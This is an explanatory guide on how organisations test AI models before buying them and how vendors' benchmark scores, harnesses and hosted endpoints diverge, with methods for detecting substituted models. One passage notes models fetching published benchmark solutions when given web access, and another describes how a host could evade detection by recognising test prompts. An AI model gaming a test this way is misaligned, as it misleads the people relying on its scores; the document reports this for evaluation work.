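# Buyers' acceptance tests of AI models and vendors' reported evaluations

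## What is a buyer's acceptance test, and how does it differ from a vendor's evaluation?

An acceptance test is one that a buyer runs, or pays someone else to run, to decide whether to take a product. Here the product is an AI model or software built on one. The buyer is the organisation that pays for the product and uses it in its own work. The vendor is the company that sells it, whether or not that company trained the model. The buyer sets a pass rule before the test begins and goes ahead with the purchase only if the product passes.

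A buyer usually sees the vendor's test results first. Vendors evaluate a model mainly to compare it with its rivals and to judge whether it is safe to release. They can do both without knowing anything about a particular buyer's work, so a published score can be accurate and the model can still do worse in a hospital or an insurance office. The difference between the vendor's reported result and the result in the buyer's use is the deployment gap.

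### What vendors publish

The most visible item is a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can test several models on the same work. The AI company Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on 14 benchmarks for a model released in November 2026, alongside scores for two other Claude models and for rivals from OpenAI and Google. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. A buyer can learn from such a table which model did best on those tasks under the conditions in the footnotes, but not whether half of the buyer's own workflows would fail.

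A system card is a document that a developer releases with a model, describing the tests it ran beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through the card for this model under headings that range from biological threats and cyberattacks to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). Most of the card concerns what harm the model could do and whether the safeguards are good enough. An insurer has some reason to care about this, since letters from strangers could contain hidden instructions, but it can't learn from the card how often the model would send a burst-pipe claim to the motor team.

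Vendors also publish customers' experiences. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, it included feedback from customers who had run their own tests with early access. These tests reflect the customers' real work, but the vendor chooses which ones to publish, and a law firm's good experience is weak evidence of how well a model will work in an insurer's post room.

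The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sees a limited role for benchmarks in purchasing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, NIST says benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

### What a score belongs to

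A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. Buyers almost always use it with a harness, the software that sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. A buyer that doesn't run the model on its own machines sends requests to an endpoint, a network address that the vendor or a cloud company operates. The finished product adds the screens, databases and office rules that staff work with. The buyer pays for all of this, while a benchmark score usually applies to a model in one harness, behind one endpoint, with one group of settings.

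The harness matters most for agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools to finish a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* tells developers that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved the result of GPT-5, a model from 2025, by up to 11% on a well-known set of programming problems.

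A score can change greatly depending on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 75% of its tries at a task, and the tries are independent. If it gets three tries and needs only one success, it passes with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three must succeed, the probability is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both figures are correct, but a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts may care about the first, while a company whose customers expect the right answer every time needs the second.

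A vendor's reported scores may also come from a configuration that an ordinary customer cannot buy. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. Three figures in the Fable 5.2 column of the benchmark table, two for cybersecurity and one for protein design, are Mythos 5.2 results, and Anthropic labels them as such.

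The other Fable scores were measured with the safeguards on but, unless otherwise noted, at the highest effort setting, where the model does the most computation before it answers. At that setting, Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on its own index of tests. Those tasks are much bigger than sorting a letter, but a buyer with thousands of letters a day would surely choose a cheaper setting, and the published score would then be for a setting the buyer does not use.

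Safeguards can make the delivered model differ even more from the tested one. In most of Anthropic's applications, another Claude model answers requests that the safeguards flag, but a customer who connects its own software must set up that fallback itself. The testing company Vals AI scored the earlier Fable 5 with and without a fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, accuracy was 93.18% when a weaker Claude model retried the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct for their setups, so a buyer needs to know whether the product it is paying for includes the fallback.

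### Acceptance testing in engineering and purchasing

Acceptance testing is much older than language models. The IEEE's standard engineering glossary, as reproduced by the software company Squoring, defines it as formal testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and to enable the customer to decide whether to accept it. A software-engineering glossary from the University of Ottawa, *acceptance testing* (2001), defines it as testing that customers do on their own initiative to decide whether software is good enough to pay for, or to choose between competing products. Buyers of AI models are usually making the second kind of decision.

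IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* describes an acceptance test as checking, from the customer's point of view, whether the delivered system does its job under the conditions it will face in service. The buyer therefore has to start by writing requirements that define that job, which is often harder than running the test. For a letter-sorting tool, the buyer must decide which destination is correct for a letter that contains two claims.

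The buyer next sets the pass rule, before seeing any results. *Certified Tester Acceptance Testing*, a syllabus from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, has testers help define acceptance criteria during the requirements phase. A buyer who has already sat through the demonstration, told the staff and seen a score of 78% will be tempted to decide that 78% is enough.

Last, a test is an acceptance test only if its result can lead the buyer to refuse the product. Other tests may still teach the buyer a lot. In many fields, the result establishes whether the supplier has met its contract, so payment can depend on it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) notes that US federal purchasing rules require agencies to test whether what they buy meets the contract. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, grades the agent on whether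 it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. Tests like these become an acceptance test once the company sets a pass rule and uses the result to decide whether to adopt a new model.

Acceptance tests for AI models need a pass rule based on a success rate, preferably with a separate limit for the most serious errors. An ordinary program that calculates an insurance premium either follows the formula or has a bug, whereas a model is right at some rate and may answer the same letter differently on two occasions. Hardware engineers have long used a similar approach, comparing measurements with tolerance limits.

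Meeting the specification may also not be enough. NIST (2024), in a document on its own AI testing programme, uses a definition under which a system must both meet its requirements and be sufficient for its intended use. If the buyer wrote poor requirements, a model can meet them and still be insufficient for that use. NIST has since drafted *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

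### Splitting the deployment gap into steps

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims letters a day. Its claims handlers send each letter to one of twelve teams, and they choose the right team 80% of the time. The insurer wants a model to propose the team, with the handler free to overrule it. It has shortlisted two models, Larch and Rowan. Before testing them, it writes down a pass rule that at least 83% of letters must reach the right team first time when handlers use the model.

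Five measurements lie between the sales brochure and the post room:

- R is the score the vendor reports, here on a public benchmark of sorting business documents.
- B is the score when others repeat that benchmark.
- S is the score on the same benchmark when the insurer runs it through the endpoint it would pay for, at settings it can afford.
- T is the model's score, working alone, on 1,000 of the insurer's own past letters, for which two experienced handlers have agreed the right team.
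- U is the share of letters that reach the right team in a pilot, with handlers using the tool.

The deployment gap is R − U, and it splits as follows:

R − U = (R − B) + (B − S) + (S − T) + (T − U)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. It is bookkeeping. Its use is that each bracket points to a different place to look for the trouble. Suppose the insurer finds this:

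| Letters or documents sorted correctly | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| R: vendor's reported score | 91% | 88% |
| B: others repeat the benchmark | 89% | 87% |
| S: benchmark through the insurer's endpoint and settings | 86% | 83% |
| T: the insurer's letters, model alone | 78% | 81% |
| U: the insurer's letters, handlers using the model | 81% | 86% |

The gap is 10 points for Larch (2 + 3 + 8 − 3) and 2 points for Rowan (1 + 4 + 2 − 5).

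The first bracket, R − B, concerns the vendor's test. Perhaps Larch's vendor used a better prompt or allowed several attempts. The insurer can ask for the details. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, international guidance presented by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends that evaluators record the model, settings, prompts and scoring method. The second bracket, B − S, concerns the service. If Larch loses 3 points because the insurer chose a low effort setting, the insurer can pay for a higher one or try another provider.

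S − T needs more care, because S and T come from different tests. Larch's drop of 8 points does not mean that it lost 8 points of ability on the way to the insurer. The letters may simply be harder than the benchmark, with bad handwriting and rambling accounts of car accidents. The benchmark may also have flattered the model through contamination, which means that test questions or answers reached it through its training data or through search during the test. On its own, then, the 8 is hard to interpret. It becomes useful beside Rowan's 2. Both models faced the same two tests, so any extra difficulty that weighs equally on both drops out of the comparison, and what remains is a swing of 6 points against Larch. Larch led by 3 on the benchmark and trails by 3 on the letters. (On 1,000 letters, chance alone can move each value of T by two or three points either way, so the insurer would want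 more letters before relying on a lead that small.)

T − U is negative for both models because the handlers catch some of the errors. The insurer can subtract U from T only because both measure the percentage of letters that go to the right team, with the same definition of "right" and the same sort of letters. It could not have done so if it had measured the pilot in minutes saved. Time savings may matter just as much as accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to them. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for benefits work in Colorado in which the reviewers liked the tool and the results improved on historical baselines, but the expected time savings did not appear. An insurer that wants to save time has to measure it directly, comparing handlers who use the tool with handlers who don't.

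Under its own rule, the insurer rejects Larch and takes Rowan. Larch had the higher score in its vendor's brochure, but it beats the unaided handlers by only one point. Rowan's small gap should not reassure the insurer too much about the vendor's figure, because the model scored 7 points lower on the insurer's letters than in the brochure, and the handlers made up 5 of those points.

Few buyers will measure all five quantities. A small broker might have only the vendor's R and its own T. A low T can be enough to refuse a model, whatever caused it. To learn whether a better endpoint or a higher effort setting would have made the model acceptable, the broker would also have to run the benchmark itself and find S.

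## Can a vendor's reported scores be reproduced?

Independent testers mostly reproduce vendors' reported scores on plain question-and-answer benchmarks, but they often get different scores on agent benchmarks, usually because they ran the model in a different harness. In the insurer's example, this is the gap between R, the vendor's score, and B, the score others get when they repeat the benchmark.

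### Where outside tests agree with vendors

The best evidence in vendors' favour comes from Epoch AI, which compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. It used eight models from 2023 to 2025, the best it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, a measure of how much that score could vary by chance. A result above about 2 or below about −2 would count as a significant difference.

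| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.0 |

None of the eight results went beyond 1. (Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.)

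This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test could easily miss overstatements smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points. The test is also a little lenient. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as chance in drawing 198 questions would produce, but the vendors used the same 198 questions, so most of that chance variation cancels when one compares the two scores. Still, the seven developers who reported their own scores were only 1.1 points above Epoch on average, a difference hardly any buyer would notice.

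GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to repeat. The tester sends a question, four possible answers and an instruction. Epoch AI found that four public code libraries for running the benchmark each use a different instruction, and their default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) range from 0 to 1. Yet when Epoch varied the instruction and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores stayed between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

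Agreement is worse across benchmarks in general. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards* and found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure. The scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of those cases (52%). The researchers made no allowance for chance, so some of the differences are just noise, but others are much too big to be explained that way. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a gap of about 22 points between Qwen's own score for Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and its score on a public leaderboard. The gap was about 18.5 points for one of Meta's Llama models, which Meta had prompted to reason step by step before answering.

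### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses on games that the foundation does not publish. Costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

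| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

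The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. Before each move, Astra produces reasoning that the tester cannot see. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the model's written notes. The Provider Adapter sends the reasoning back to the model with the next request, a practice OpenAI calls retained reasoning. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

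Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The adapter also made Astra cheaper to run, because a model that remembers its plans doesn't have to work them out again. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that vendors charge for). ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so differences of about a point between the adapter's scores mean little.

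OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers read the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old messages instead of dropping them raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it argued that a generic harness understates the performance customers get. OpenAI prefers the higher number, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports its point.

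There is also a decent case for the generic harness, which puts every vendor's model under the same conditions and excludes harnesses in which human engineers have already done part of the work. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Unlike that harness, the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both the generic harness and the Provider Adapter.

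Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote named the harness used for Astra, but Sol's figure came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. A company that already runs Sol with both settings on and is considering an upgrade needs a third comparison, with both models in the adapter.

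A buyer's own test can therefore score a model too low or too high. Suppose the insurer wants an agent that settles a claim over twenty steps. If its engineers connect the model through a plain interface that discards the reasoning after each step, they may reject a good product. The problem hardly arises in sorting letters, because each letter is a single question. The insurer should ask which settings the vendor recommends and try them before rejecting the model. But if the insurer's live system can't keep the reasoning either, the low score is the right one for that insurer.

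Professional testers also make setup mistakes that lower a model's score. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of a set of real programming problems with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some models often failed to call Epoch's tools correctly, and each failed call could make them fail the task. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that models' scores improved significantly after it rebuilt its harness and test environments and changed its token limits in February 2026. Scores can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the common standard one.

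### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that, for long tasks and among models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, went from 45.9% to 55.4% when testers moved it to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On another programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

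Experiments with better controls have since found smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. They also repeated runs with the same model and harness to measure how much scores vary when neither changes. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness flipped the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same as rerunning without a change. Changing the model flipped 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

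The exceptions were large, though. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. OpenCode probably did worse with the Qwen model because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and nearly all of those attempts failed. Costs varied more than scores did, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

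Other results support this. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that scores varied about five times as much with the model as with the harness. This is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues than it seems, because the eight models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a buyer's shortlist rarely covers such a wide range.

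Some models' scores also vary more between harnesses than others' do. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks in Claude Code and 70% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 stayed between 78% and 79% in all four harnesses.

The model probably matters more than the harness, as long as the harness is mature and properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Because nobody can tell in advance which model will suit which harness, the buyer should test the pair it intends to use, and run that test twice before reading much into a difference of a few points.

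### When the tested model or the published number changes

Sometimes a reported score can't be reproduced because the company tested a different model from the one it sold, rather than because of the harness. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%.

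According to BusinessGhana, which reprinted a TechCrunch report, Epoch pointed out that the two tests had used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. OpenAI had also used much more computation in its test, and the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. So the 25% may well have been accurate, but in April customers could not buy the model that produced it. The score is long out of date, since OpenAI now reports 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

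A published number can also change after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch page from 3 September 2026 and found that OpenAI had edited several figures within hours. It then changed some of them again:

| Figure on the launch page | First version | Later that day | After further edits |
|---|---|---|---|
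| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's recent-vulnerability version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models fairly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because test setups are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns evaluations under different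 conditions to get the best score. They also complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

The edits look more like haste than a plan to inflate Astra's scores. Some helped Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on a medical benchmark, and OpenAI soon reversed the ones that had helped Astra most. But OpenAI's explanations are weak. It told Forlini that the 11.5% for Sol on the cybersecurity test came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote on the launch page, it instead attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, which it says real customers would not face. The test covers only 20 vulnerabilities, so the two scores differ by roughly one vulnerability.

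A buyer who copied the table on the evening of 3 September would have had several figures that disappeared from it within days. A dated copy of any score that a purchase depends on is worth saving.

Scores for rival models deserve extra care because the company that publishes the comparison often hasn't tested those models itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on models whose weights are free to download. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. They reran the rivals in their own setup in only 8. A three-point lead in such a comparison could come entirely from the difference between two harnesses.

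### What someone needs to know to repeat a score

Most published scores come with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting. The temperature was missing from 94% and the maximum length of the output from 96%, and no result for an agent gave the limits on the run. Developers did worse than outsiders. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both had reported, outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. (Some of the missing details may sit in system cards or footnotes that the collection did not take in.)

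Some evaluators document their tests better. Epoch AI publishes its full prompt for SWE-bench Verified, its tools and token limits, its reason for leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks, and a dated log of every change to the setup. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026) lists the harness, cost and running time beside each score.

A buyer can ask its vendor for the following:

1. The exact model version, effort setting and endpoint. The endpoint matters because an open model can score differently with different hosting companies.
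2. The harness and its version, with the prompt and tools, and whether it keeps the model's reasoning between steps.
3. The tasks in the test, and any that the vendor left out. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3, because of technical difficulties.
4. The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result. The scores in OpenAI's Astra table are the maximum at any effort level.
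5. The limits on time, turns and tokens.
6. Whether the model could use the internet. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of attempts. The researchers threw those runs away.
7. The grader. If another model graded the answers, the buyer needs its name and version too.
8. The transcripts of the runs, or at least a sample. They show whether a failed attempt was the model's fault or the harness's.

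The buyer should first run a sample of the benchmark with the vendor's settings. If the score is close to the reported one, the buyer can switch to its own endpoint, harness and effort level one at a time to see which change lowers the score.

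## Is the model the buyer receives the one that was tested, and does it stay the same?

The model a buyer receives is often not quite the one that was tested. Hosting companies set up the same model in different ways, safety filters send some requests to a weaker model, and vendors change the service after the sale. These differences can appear months after a model has passed its acceptance test. In the insurer's example, they are part of B − S, the gap between the score others get on a benchmark and the score the insurer gets through its own endpoint.

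### The same open model from different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies compete to run it for customers. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on five open models from 2025 through various hosts, keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied by host. The hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Other new models have had similar trouble at launch, until the hosts fixed the bugs.

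Most of the causes were mundane:

- Some hosts turned requests away because too many had arrived at once. This rate limiting mainly hit GLM-4.6 when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.
- Some hosts returned empty answers, or answers that broke off before reaching the length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras allowed shorter outputs than they advertised, so long answers stopped in the middle.
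- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.
- A few answers ran past Epoch's ten-minute limit, and now and then a model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. This is harsher than its usual practice of rerunning until there are no errors, so part of the spread reflects the hosts' reliability rather than the quality of their answers. The insurer would care about both, but the remedies differ. It can wait an hour to process a letter that hits a rate limit, but it could mistake an answer that was cut off for the model's error and reject a good model.

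The developer's own endpoint is the natural standard for comparison. Epoch points out that it often has weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts, so a buyer may not want to send its own letters there. The buyer can instead run a public benchmark on both the developer's endpoint and its chosen host, and check whether the scores are about the same.

### Checking which model answers

A host can also deliberately serve a different model that costs less to run, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These are resellers that offer closed models in countries where the vendor does not sell them, without documenting where their access comes from. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check,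 which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

A fingerprint can't prove which model answered, and the researchers chose popular resellers rather than a random sample. A company that buys from the vendor or a large cloud provider probably faces much less risk. Still, a 47-point gap is a good reason to avoid a cheap reseller that won't say where its access comes from.

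If the insurer tests through the endpoint it will use, a pass shows that the model served that day met its requirements, even if the host substituted it for the one named on the invoice. But substitution still matters because the vendor's safety tests and everyone else's results were obtained on the named model, the insurer is paying too much, and the host can swap models again after the insurer signs.

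A model's own answer is weak evidence of which model it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that open models could give their family name and developer, but under 5% of their answers about size or quantisation were correct. A host can also make a model give a different name by adding one line of hidden instructions. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Even with randomness turned off, none of 100 answers from various hosts exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. A buyer therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

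#### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a copy they trust and from the endpoint they want to check. They then test whether one model could have produced both sets. Their measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Let A be the average for two answers from the trusted copy, B′ the average for two answers from the endpoint, and C the average for one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is

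A + B′ − 2C

Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the endpoint also agree at 12, and mixed pairs, with one answer from each, agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the same model had written all the answers, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others and the distance would be close to 0. To check whether 6 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If hardly any shuffle gives 6 or more, the sources differ.

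Ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts are enough for a useful test. In simulations, the median detection rate was 77.4% across alterations such as quantisation and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. In the summer of 2024, the researchers checked 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as did those of Azure and Deepinfra.)

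Those results are too old to help anyone choose a host today. They also show that a different model isn't necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

#### The rank-based test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests an endpoint using only one answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts. The tester must also run a separate copy of the model, so the method works only for open models. The copy writes 100 answers to each prompt and scores every answer, including the endpoint's, by how unexpected its words are given the copy's predictions. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores, so its ranks spread out evenly over the 100 prompts. If the host has altered the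 model, the ranks bunch together.

The researchers varied the share of altered traffic from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. For copies quantised to 4 bits per number, the average was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies, it was 13% for a Llama model and 5% for the other two. The test raises false alarms up to 5% of the time, so it was useless for detecting 8-bit copies of those two models. It was much better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, with averages of 86% to 90%.

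In this study, the two-sample test flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model every time. The host was only leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time. A buyer should read a few raw answers before accusing a host.

#### IRIS

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that asks the endpoint for random digits or letters. Language models' choices aren't truly random, and each model has different biases, so a program can learn to tell them apart. IRIS needs sample answers from a trusted endpoint but no copy of the model, so it also works for closed models. It can estimate what share of requests a host has diverted to another model, and can identify the substitute if it is among the models already sampled.

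The number of queries needed to detect a substitute model depends on the share of requests it answers. For a typical pair of models, detection took about 8 queries when the substitute answered 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Halving the share doubles the number of queries because revealing answers appear half as often. These figures come from a somewhat idealised comparison. A stricter version with 80 queries detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged an endpoint that had made no substitution 1.7% of the time. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mostly closely related models that the method could not separate well.

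| | Two-sample test | Rank-based test | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the endpoint | 200–250 | 100 | 80 in the stricter version |
| What the buyer compares with | A trusted copy, or earlier answers from the same endpoint | Its own copy of the model | A trusted endpoint |
| Closed models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likely to miss | A substitute that answers only some requests | 8-bit copies | Close relatives, lower reasoning effort |

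IRIS leaves out reasoning effort because it is designed to detect hosts that swap models to save money. A buyer who suspects the host has turned the effort down has to test for that separately, for example by comparing answer lengths and scores at two effort settings.

IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open model. Differences between hosts have therefore persisted since 2024, and the buyer has to find out whether they matter for its own work.

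### How a dishonest host could pass

The simplest way for a host to evade detection is to substitute another model only part of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with genuine ones. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the two-sample test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag the genuine model. A host can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to spot, and requests for random digits also look unlike normal use. The IRIS paper by Zhang and colleagues cites a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

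Ordinary prompts are harder for the host to recognize as tests. Zhu and colleagues designed their test around such prompts, but have not tried it against a host that knows the method. The insurer's own letters are better still. If the insurer sends them at irregular times among the day's post, the host would have trouble telling which ones the insurer is grading.

Two other checks are stronger but depend on the host. Some endpoints return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text. Even slight changes to the model alter these numbers. But the buyer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and in March 2025 neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Anthropic returned log probabilities. The other check is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can certify which model it is running. The host has to offer it, but it reduced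 total output by less than 3% when Cai and colleagues sent 64 requests at once.

For most buyers, the cases that can't be detected also do less harm. A quantised copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, against 78.2% for the original. The much smaller Llama 3 8B was one exception, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on mathematics problems when quantised. An insurer that buys a well-known model from a large cloud company could reasonably run the cheap two-sample test once and spend the rest of its effort testing the model on its own letters.

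### When safeguards pass a request to another model

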